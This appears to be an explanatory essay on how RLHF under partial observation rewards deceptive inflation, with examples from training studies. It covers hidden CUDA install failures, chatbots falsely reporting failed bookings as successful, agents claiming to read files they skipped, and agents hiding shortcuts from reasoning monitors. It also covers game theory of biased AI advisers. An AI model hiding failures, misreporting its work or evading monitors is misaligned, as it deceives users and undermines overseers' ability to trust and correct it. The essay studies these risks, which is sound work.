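Developers train AI systems on such reports through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two pieces of an AI's work and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices by scoring each piece of work, then train the AI to get high scores. If raters see everything the AI did and make only Boltzmann errors, developers can learn from enough comparisons how much the raters value each course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

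Raters often see only part of an AI's work. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, for example, has rarely read the web pages behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches in such cases. At the start, nobody has given the AI a goal of its own, and the only problem is that the AI sees the full state of the world while the rater sees only a log. Training then creates a conflict of goals, because it rewards work that looks good to the rater, whether or not it is good.

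### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *return*, G, is the total true reward from a course of events. A rater who sees only observations has to guess which events produced them, and judges the work by its expected return under that guess. Lang and colleagues call this expected return G_obs. If the developers assume the rater sees everything, the reward model learns G_obs instead of G.

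The rater can err in either direction:

overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average apparent return. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher, so it looks better but raters overestimate it more. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower, so raters undervalue it less but it does worse work. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

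The paper's main theorem applies when each state of the world always produces the same observation. In that case, a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs.

For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that maximizes J_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that maximizes J, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both. Higher overestimation error together with higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation error together with lower J is overjustification.

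### Hiding a failed installation

One of Lang and colleagues' examples again involves installing CUDA. The AI first installs some drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with error messages suppressed. A successful installation adds 10 points and always appears in the log. If the installation fails, the AI loses 5 points if the log shows the failure and 6 if it suppressed the message, because the user dislikes hidden failures.

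A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after installing the drivers, so raters who see that log have to guess which happened. The table gives the true and apparent average returns in two cases. In case A, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and raters who see the ambiguous log put the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. In case B, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and raters who see that log put the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

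| Policy after installing the drivers | A: true | A: apparent | B: true | B: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In case A, the AI should attempt the installation with normal logging. But raters value the ambiguous log produced by suppressing errors at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, and a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. RLHF therefore teaches the AI to suppress errors, an example of deceptive inflation. When errors are suppressed, raters overestimate the return by 3 points in the half of cases where the installation fails, so the average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero under normal logging.

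These raters reward hiding even though they think a hidden failure is as likely as not. With these payoffs, they would stop rewarding it only if they put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%.

Case B shows how such strong suspicion can lead to overjustification. CUDA will probably fail to install, so the AI should stop after the drivers and keep its 1 point. But raters who see the resulting log are 90% sure that it hides a failure. RLHF then teaches the AI to attempt the installation with full logging, for a true average of −2.5 points, because raters score a visible failure higher than a log that doesn't mention CUDA. The underestimation error falls from 5.4 to zero, but the user is 3.5 points worse off.

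As in assistance games, knowing the AI's exact policy would protect raters who reason perfectly, because apparent and true returns would then be equal on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### What modelling the rater's view can repair

Developers could instead build into the learning algorithm what raters see and what they conclude from it. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters on four cases, including the two above. Standard RLHF produced the wrong policy in all four, while the version that accounted for the raters' partial view produced the right one in three.

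It failed in case A, where the ratings don't contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so the ratings depend only on the average value of the two outcomes. If raters think both are equally likely, the true returns of 11 for each produce the same ratings as returns of 1 for success with normal logging and 21 for success with errors suppressed. An algorithm that settles on the second pair will teach the AI to suppress errors, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the rater. Lang and colleagues' theory implies the same ambiguity in case B, and they attribute the correct result there to luck.

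Where the ratings do settle the question, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. But developers still need a reasonable model of those beliefs, which differ from person to person and never cover every detail of a complex computer system. Lang and colleagues mention two ways to give raters a better view instead. Developers could pay for some ratings based on the full record and mix them with cheaper ones, or let raters question the AI about what happened. Questioning helps only if the answers reflect what the AI has registered, and Lang and colleagues describe ensuring this as an unsolved problem.

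### Language models trained to convince

The theorem applies to exactly optimal policies learned from unlimited comparisons. It doesn't establish how large the effect will be or whether ordinary training will produce such policies. Two experiments from 2024 tested for the effect in language models that were small even then.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. The judges could in principle have checked everything, but their time was limited. After RLHF, the models convinced the judges more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. Some models had learned to support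 wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few tests a person was likely to try.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead people. To check whether an imperfect reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward, which counted only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the models explained their answers, and judges often marked those answers "unsure". So an accurate reward removed much of the incentive to mislead, but it didn't produce work that people could recognise as good. In Lang and colleagues' terms, using such a reward risks replacing overestimation with underestimation.

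Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied ratings from users themselves. They trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users, played by another language model, in settings such as booking travel and talking through personal problems. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In a near-textbook case of deceptive inflation, for example, a chatbot might say that a failed booking had gone through, since the user gave a rating before finding out.

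The training also taught chatbots to identify and target users who were susceptible to manipulation, even when only 2% of users were, while treating everyone else properly. A developer who samples a few hundred conversations could easily miss this. Williams and Carroll tried further safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of reward can teach, but not how often real users would reward manipulation.

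### What developers found in 2026

By 2026, leading models were doing long tasks on their own and writing reports for users who hadn't watched them work. Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this situation, because in their model the rater's observations depend only on the state of the world and the AI never describes its own work. The later evidence is therefore about a related problem.

Google's case comes closest to an experiment on training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, which it produces before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.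 (Dragan is also one of Lang's co-authors.)

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. During the run, features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If these features track the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many silent ones by the end (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. As in case A, the training punished visible admissions of shortcuts more reliably than the shortcuts themselves.

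OpenAI found a similar gap in finished models. In November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

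OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this called "Blocker Deception". Whether the name fits depends on whether a model's report makes a false claim about the missing file or merely doesn't mention it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the card's summary, which refers to *known* obstacles, so ignorance doesn't explain the omissions.

This problem affects agents from more than one company. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked twelve leading coding agents to review collections of code or documents, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent skipped some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So in roughly half of all runs, the agent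 skipped files without disclosing it. In those runs, it missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where it opened every file. When agents could delegate to helper agents, they covered more files but still wrote misleading reports.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But OpenAI's results show that a model can behave better during a task and still give a less complete account of it afterwards.

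### Is partial feedback the cause?

Google's is the only 2026 finding that comes from comparing training runs. Tests of finished models measure what the models leave out, but can't show whether they learned to do this from raters who saw only part of their work. A coding agent might not mention files it didn't read because raters liked confident reports, because it imitates human reports with similar omissions, or because it lost track of what it had read during a long task.

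The same incentive can arise without human raters. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule gains 10 points and the penalty is 30, for example, training favours breaking it whenever the chance of detection is below one in three. More training can then make the agent less safe, because it gets better at avoiding the monitor. Baum adds that safety training may not solve this if the agent can distinguish it from ordinary tasks, because the agent can learn to follow the rules only during safety training. The chatbots that manipulated 2% of their users had learned a similar distinction. Like Lang and colleagues' theorem, Baum's argument is about what the reward favours and doesn't establish how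 far a given model has followed that incentive.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups. A method like this could show how much less often an AI would write misleading reports if raters saw the whole record of its work.

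## How much can an AI credibly tell a human when their interests differ?

Suppose a person knows that the AI advising them has different goals from theirs and has information they need. Ignoring its advice wastes that information, but believing all of it lets the AI make the decision. Game theorists have worked out how much information can get through when messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that they are free to send, not binding and impossible to check.

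Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) presents the standard model. In this model, a receiver can believe a somewhat biased sender only if the sender is vague, and a more biased sender has to be vaguer.

### A garage with an interest in repairs

Suppose the buyer from the earlier example now owns the car and takes it to a garage, where an AI inspects it and advises on repairs. Let ω be the amount of work the car needs, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete overhaul. Only the AI knows ω, and the owner thinks every value is equally likely. The AI sends a message, and the owner then chooses an amount of work, a. Their payoffs are

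owner: −(a − ω)²

AI: −(a − ω − b)²

The owner wants the action a to equal ω, and the AI wants it to equal ω + b. The *bias*, b, is the distance between the action the AI wants and the action the owner would want if fully informed. Both the owner and the AI know b.

The AI wants to sell some unnecessary work, but it doesn't want to sell an overhaul to someone who needs new wiper blades. This restraint makes communication possible. An AI that always wanted the biggest possible sale would send whichever message produced it, whatever the state of the car, so the owner would learn nothing from its messages.

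An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which neither party can do better by changing only their own. If b is above zero, the AI never tells the whole truth in equilibrium. Suppose b is 0.12, the car needs 0.26, and the owner buys whatever the AI recommends. The AI gains by recommending 0.38. If the owner expects this and subtracts 0.12, the AI gains by recommending 0.50. A private code wouldn't help either, because if every value of ω had its own message, an AI that saw 0.26 could send the message for 0.38.

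Vague messages remove the incentive to exaggerate slightly. If the AI can say only "minor work" or "major work", a false message changes the owner's choice a lot, which may be more than suits the AI's goals.

### How vague the AI has to be

In an informative equilibrium, the AI reveals only which of N intervals contains ω. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) derives the lengths of these intervals and uses the model to test language models.

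Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_N = 1. An owner who knows only that ω lies between t_(j−1) and t_j does best by choosing the midpoint, a_j. When ω is exactly at the boundary t_j, the AI must be indifferent between a_j and the next action up, a_(j+1). If it preferred the higher action there, it would also prefer it just below the boundary and would send the wrong message. The AI's ideal action at the boundary, t_j + b, is therefore halfway between the two:

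t_j + b = (a_j + a_(j+1))/2 = (t_(j−1) + 2t_j + t_(j+1))/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t_(j+1) − t_j = (t_j − t_(j−1)) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the last by 4b. So the AI can be fairly precise when it reports that the car needs little work, which is the report the garage least wants to make, but it has to be vaguer when it reports that the car needs a lot.

If the first interval has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest number of intervals that satisfies this is

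N_max = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With b = 0.12, the expression inside the brackets is about 1.60, so the AI can use at most two intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second 0.74. The AI says "minor work" if ω is below 0.26 and "major work" otherwise, and the owner buys 0.13 or 0.63. When the car needs exactly 0.26, the AI wants the owner to buy 0.38. That is 0.25 from both 0.13 and 0.63, so the AI is indifferent between the two messages, as required.

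The conflict also hurts the AI. The table shows average losses, which are the payoffs with the sign reversed, for b = 0.12.

| What the owner learns | Owner's loss | AI's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0.0144 |
| "Minor" or "major" | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Nothing | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

An AI and its owner would both do better if the AI could tell the whole truth and be believed, so even a biased AI could gain from a way to commit to telling the truth or from evidence that the owner can check.

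Once b reaches 1/4, the AI can't tell the owner anything useful. Two intervals are possible only if 4b is less than 1, because the second must be 4b longer than the first and both must fit between 0 and 1. At b = 1/4, an AI that sees a perfect car wants the owner to buy 0.25, halfway between the 0 an informed owner would buy and the 0.5 an uninformed owner would buy. With a larger bias, the AI would rather leave the owner uninformed even when the car is perfect.

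An uninformative equilibrium, which game theorists call *babbling*, exists at every level of bias, including zero. If the owner ignores all messages, the AI has no reason to make them informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the owner loses nothing by ignoring them. An equilibrium also exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum, so the model limits how much the AI can reveal but doesn't predict that it will reveal that much. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) summarises the classical theory as predicting only babbling when incentives diverge. In Crawford and Sobel's model with these payoffs, that is true only when b is at least 1/4.

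### People reveal more than the theory allows

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a simplified version of the model on students, mostly undergraduates at UCLA. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, and senders earned most if the receiver chose a number above it by a known amount, called the bias. No two students played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

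Because the numbers are two apart, a sender with a bias of 0.5 has no reason to report one as the next, so full honesty is an equilibrium. With a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the experiment.

| Bias | True number and message: theory | Actual | Message and action: theory | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
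| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| 1.2 | 0.750 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.794 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.542 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But whenever the theory ruled out full honesty, senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than it allows. Cai and Wang (2006) call this *overcommunication* in the published version of the study, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*.

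With a bias of 4, receivers earned 65.84 points on average, less than the 71.59 they could have expected if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. Senders earned 36.89, compared with 29.46 in the babbling equilibrium, where receivers ignore the messages. When senders sent the message "5", the true number was 1 in about 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%. Many had evidently added the bias of 4 to a true number of 1.

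Cai and Wang explain this by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe what they are told. A more strategic sender names the action they want, and a more strategic receiver subtracts the bias from the message. These types can be mismatched, so a receiver who subtracts the bias will undershoot if the sender was honest, and one who doesn't will overshoot if the sender exaggerated. This helps explain why, with biases of 1.2 and 2, receivers' actions tracked the true number less closely than in equilibrium, even though the messages were more informative. About 75% of the students fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds.

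Another possible explanation is that people dislike lying. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) compared the two explanations in an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong. The sender saw whether a colour was blue or green and could send "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver could bet on blue, bet on green or take a safe payment of 50. Both did well if the receiver correctly bet on blue, but the sender did badly if the receiver bet on green. In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing and takes the safe payment. In the main version, receivers earned 57.56 on average, so the messages conveyed some information.

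In that version, students played in teams of two and wrote advice to their teammates before deciding, which revealed what they expected the other side to do. Most truthful messages were the most profitable choice given those expectations. Some students honestly reported a dice roll when lying would have paid more, but they were not reliably more truthful in the colour game. Kindness doesn't explain the result, because senders behaved much the same whether or not the round counted towards their opponent's pay.

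When the colour was green, 53% of messages were "Either", which avoided an outright lie, and 43% were "Blue". Because senders rarely said "Either" when the colour was blue, a receiver who saw that message could infer green with 92% confidence. But receivers most often took the message literally and accepted the safe payment.

Overcommunication also depends on the game. The same students' messages about what they intended to do next carried no useful information. *Cheap Talk Games* also reports overcommunication among Taiwanese students, but their behaviour was closer to equilibrium when the game had three possible states instead of five. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with privately known preferences competed for one receiver. The senders exaggerated more as the experiment went on, and communication broke down. People's extra candour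 may therefore not last in every setting.

### Language models as biased advisers

In June 2026, Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender. They told each model the bias and the state to six decimal places, and asked for one short message. In a neutral prompt, they gave both payoff formulas. In another, they told the model to maximise its own payoff and described in words what each side wanted. In a third, they said that accurate and honest communication was important, and gave only the model's own payoff formula. The main design had five levels of bias and 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt.

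The study first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, and later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including further variations, it made 39,569 calls to the eight models. Llama broke the required format in 16.4% of its replies, so the pooled results exclude it.

To measure information, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into twenty equal bins and estimated how much each message reduced uncertainty about which bin the state was in. Scores range from 0 (no uncertainty removed) to 1 (all of it removed).

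| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. Like people, they revealed less as the bias grew, but still far more than this limit.

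When they had a bias, they typically did this by reporting the state plus the bias (ω + b) rather than the true state. At b = 0.01, for example, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. With no bias, they reported the state exactly.

The models revealed almost the same amount under the payoff-maximising prompt as under the honesty prompt. The 99.5% figure covers all three prompts, so at that level of bias the models nearly always inflated their reports, even when told that honesty mattered. Whether this was dishonest depends on what the number meant. The prompt asked for a message but didn't say that it had to state ω, so "0.38" could be a false claim about the state or an open recommendation of the action the model wanted.

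### Who a constant exaggeration misleads

Suppose the garage's AI always adds 0.12, so it reports 0.38 for a car that needs 0.26. This exaggeration removes no information, so an owner who knows about it can subtract 0.12 and buy the right amount of work. That owner loses nothing, and the AI loses b², or 0.0144, because it doesn't get the extra work it wanted. An owner who takes the report literally buys 0.38, so the AI loses nothing and the owner loses 0.0144.

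To correct for the bias, the owner has to know its size. An owner who thinks the AI adds 0.04 will still buy 0.08 too much. If the owner corrects fully, the AI could gain by adding 0.24 instead, so constant exaggeration isn't an equilibrium.

The receiver in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' benchmark was a statistical program that had learned from each model's other messages how its reports corresponded to the true states. The program therefore corrected for exaggeration automatically, and most of the loss from the bias fell on the models. But many of Cai and Wang's human receivers corrected too little, even though they knew the bias. The benchmark shows that the models' messages contained the information, but people might not have extracted it.

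### What changed when the models knew the number of intervals

The models may have revealed so much because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did.

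The hint made messages less informative in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, and left the sender worse off in 29. Withholding information hurts the sender in this design because the statistical receiver adapts to whatever policy the sender uses. At b = 0.12, a model that reveals everything loses 0.0144, while one that follows the equilibrium loses 0.0496. The results therefore don't show what these models would do if being vague gave them a better outcome.

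These results also don't show that the reasoning models worked out the intervals for themselves. The formula is standard and was very likely in their training data. In a further test, the prompt overstated the number of intervals by two, which made an equilibrium impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 usually followed the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". The data for GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 were incomplete in this test.

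The planned analysis initially hid the effect of the correct hint. The program that interpreted messages took the first number it found, so it treated "Interval 7" and "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as points on the same scale. This gave GPT-5.5 an information score of 0.170 at b = 0.01, even though 80% of its messages stated the exact equilibrium intervals. Correcting the error raised the score to 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529. The percentages of correct intervals come directly from the text of the messages, so they don't depend on this program.

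### Senders that learn from rewards

Nobody had trained the benchmark's models to play this game, but a company could train an adviser by reinforcement learning on what its customers do. Two simulation studies of this kind of training reach conflicting conclusions.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had a sender and a receiver learn by trial and error. Each kept a running estimate of every choice's payoff, usually picked the choice with the highest estimate, and experimented less over time. With six possible states, they usually settled into an equilibrium after fewer than a million rounds. They communicated less as the bias rose, and not at all above 0.3, where babbling is the only equilibrium in this version of the game. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most or second most informative equilibrium. Unlike people and language models, they didn't overcommunicate.

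When the bias was small but not close to zero, the learners often revealed less than they could have. In the six-state version, full honesty is still an equilibrium for biases below 0.1 because the states are 0.2 apart, but the learners reached it only when the bias was nearly zero.

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) used a similar learning sender, but their receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds to it perfectly. They prove that, unless the bias is too small to matter, the sender's policy keeps changing and never settles into any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria.

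In their simulations, the sender used the same message for all states above some cutoff. Below the cutoff, it gave almost every state its own message, but kept changing which message went with which state. A sender that sees one state gains by using the message for a slightly higher one, so messages gradually shift to lower states. Eventually, the sender uses the message for the lowest state only in occasional random experiments. The receiver then learns nothing from that message and responds to it with a middling action. That response makes the message attractive to a sender that sees a middling state, and the cycle continues. The receiver kept up with every change, so the messages stayed informative. Both parties did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

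The two studies therefore differ on whether learning leads to an equilibrium and whether it can do better than the best equilibrium. They also differ on experimentation: Condorelli and Furlan found that more experimentation brought the learners closer to the best equilibrium, while Calvano and colleagues found that reducing experimentation more slowly made a biased sender worse off. When the sender and receiver had a common payoff, however, the slower reduction nearly always led to full honesty.

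The studies most likely disagree because their receivers differed. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learned by the same method as the sender, while Calvano and colleagues' receiver adapted instantly. The studies also differed in the number of states and in whether experimentation ever stopped completely, and neither isolated these factors. Calvano and colleagues show that their results hold if the receiver learns, as long as it learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information and that communication might collapse into babbling.

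Their motivating example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to hosts but may prefer different prices than they do. A host who notices every change in how the platform makes its suggestions is like their receiver. A host who sees a few suggestions a month and doesn't know when the algorithm has changed is closer to the slow receiver in their conjecture, which neither study tested.

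## Do commitment, checkable evidence or rival advisers make a biased AI more useful?

A biased AI whose messages are cheap talk has to be vague to be believed, and if its bias is large enough it can't tell the human anything useful. The AI might be more useful if it could commit to a reporting rule or show evidence that the human can check, or if it had to compete with other advisers. Unless stated otherwise, the AI in this section has private information and goals that conflict with the human's.

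### Committing to a reporting rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a sender who commits in advance to a known rule for turning facts into messages. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict, but the same analysis applies to an AI selling used cars. Suppose 30% of cars are good, only the AI knows which, and its goal is to sell the car whether or not it is good. The buyer gets 1 point for buying a good car or declining a bad one and 0 otherwise, so they buy if they think the car is at least 50% likely to be good.

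Without advice, the buyer never buys and is right 70% of the time. Cheap talk doesn't change this, because the AI would recommend every car. An AI that committed to honesty would sell the 30% of cars that are good. But it can sell more by committing to recommend every good car and a random 3/7 of the bad ones. It then recommends 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all cars. Half of those are good, which is just enough for the buyer to follow the advice.

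The buyer gains nothing from this, because they are right about the 30% of cars that are good and the 40% that the AI doesn't recommend, which is again 70%. The AI gives the buyer some information, but only enough to persuade them to buy.

Commitment helps the garage customer from the cheap-talk model much more. In that model, the AI's average loss always equals the customer's plus b², so the AI does best by committing to tell the whole truth. Commitment doesn't help the buyer because the seller's AI prefers the same outcome whatever the facts, while the outcome the garage's AI prefers depends on the car's condition.

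### A ceiling on what the human gains

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, worked out how much a human can gain from an AI that always favors the same answer. In their model, the world consists of n yes-or-no facts, and the human scores a point for each one they guess correctly. The AI, which sees the facts, commits to a rule for reporting them and scores a point each time the human guesses "yes". For example, the facts might be whether each part of a car is sound, and the AI would score a point for each part the buyer guesses is sound.

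Let R₀ be the human's expected score without advice. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI uses the rule that is best for itself, the human's expected score is at most

(n + R₀)/2.

A fully informed human would score n, so the advice closes at most half the gap between n and R₀, the human's score from guessing without advice. Because R₀ is at least n/2, the advice can raise the human's score to at most 1.5 times R₀.

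The proof relies on a limit to what the human and the AI can earn together, which is 2 points on a fact whose true value is 1 and 1 point on a fact whose true value is 0. A higher score for the AI therefore lowers the most the human can earn. The AI can guarantee itself a fairly high score by drawing a decoy list of facts at random from the human's prior beliefs and showing it alongside the real list, without indicating which is which. The human can then do no better than to guess 1 wherever either list has a 1. The AI's best rule must earn it at least as much as this one, so the human earns at most (n + R₀)/2.

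If the facts are independent, the human gains nothing, because the AI can apply the used-car rule to each fact separately. The human can gain when the facts are correlated, since a message about one fact then reveals something about the others. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six facts in which each of the AI's messages narrows the possibilities to two equally likely lists. The human scores 3.1 without advice and 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The AI still scores more than the human, getting 5 of its 6 possible points. The largest possible ratio is unknown but lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

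### Can a deployed model commit?

Researchers disagree about whether these results apply to language models. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their benchmark because a model usually gives advice after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind itself to a rule that outsiders have verified. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that persuasion is the better fit, because RLHF turns a model into a policy for producing text that people approve of. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) also treat deployment as commitment, because developers fix a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) at great expense before anyone uses it. They add that cheap talk may become more relevant as AI agents change more over time.

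Part of the disagreement arises because commitment requires the sender to keep to a rule and, as *Information Bargaining* (2025) explains, the receiver to know that rule before the message arrives. Fixed weights help the sender keep to its rule, although a developer can still replace the model or change its instructions. But fixing the weights doesn't show the user what the rule is. A buyer who uses the AI once can't tell whether it recommends 3/7 of bad cars or all of them. If it recommends all of them, a buyer who follows its advice will be right only 30% of the time.

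Users could learn the rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a receiver who learns it over repeated rounds, and gives a minimum number of observations needed before the sender can do almost as well as if the receiver had known the rule from the start. Few people buy enough cars to learn this way, but a consumer organisation could test a model on thousands of cases and publish how often it recommends bad ones. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the AI states its own rule during the conversation, but that statement is also cheap talk unless someone checks it.

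Knowing the rule may not protect the buyer if the AI can influence their initial beliefs. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, extend the persuasion model to include *framing*, such as an advertising slogan, which carries no information about the particular product but still changes people's beliefs. Suppose a slogan convinces the buyer that 40% of the cars are good, when the true figure is still 30%. The AI can then recommend two-thirds of the bad cars and the buyer will still follow its advice. The buyer will be right only 53% of the time, compared with 70% if they ignored the AI.

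### Evidence the AI can't forge

Suppose the AI has an inspection report that it can show or withhold but can't alter. The report scores the car from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the AI wants the buyer's estimate of the score to be as high as possible. If the AI never showed reports, the buyer would estimate 3, so an AI with a 4 or a 5 would gain by showing its report. The buyer would then take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3 and estimate 2, so an AI with a 3 would show its report too. That lowers the estimate for silence to 1.5, so an AI with a 2 also shows its report. The buyer can then conclude that a silent AI has a 1, and so learns the score in every case, however biased the AI is.

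Paul Milgrom published this *unravelling* argument in 1981. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, describe why it often fails in practice: checking costs something, many claims can't be checked, and evidence is sometimes unavailable. If the buyer doesn't know whether a report exists, silence may be innocent. Suppose only half of cars have reports. In equilibrium, the AI shows scores of 3 or more and hides the rest, and a buyer who sees no report estimates

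(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5)/0.7 ≈ 2.57.

An AI with a score of 2 now does better by staying silent, so the unravelling stops. A public register of which cars had been inspected would restart it, even if the register didn't list the scores.

Evidence also helps less if the AI chooses what to measure. Kamenica (2019) points out that full commitment leads to the same outcomes as letting the sender publicly choose how much to find out and then decide which verifiable results to reveal. In the used-car example, the AI could order an inspection that passes every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones. The certificates would be genuine, but the buyer would again be right 70% of the time.

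### When only some claims can be checked

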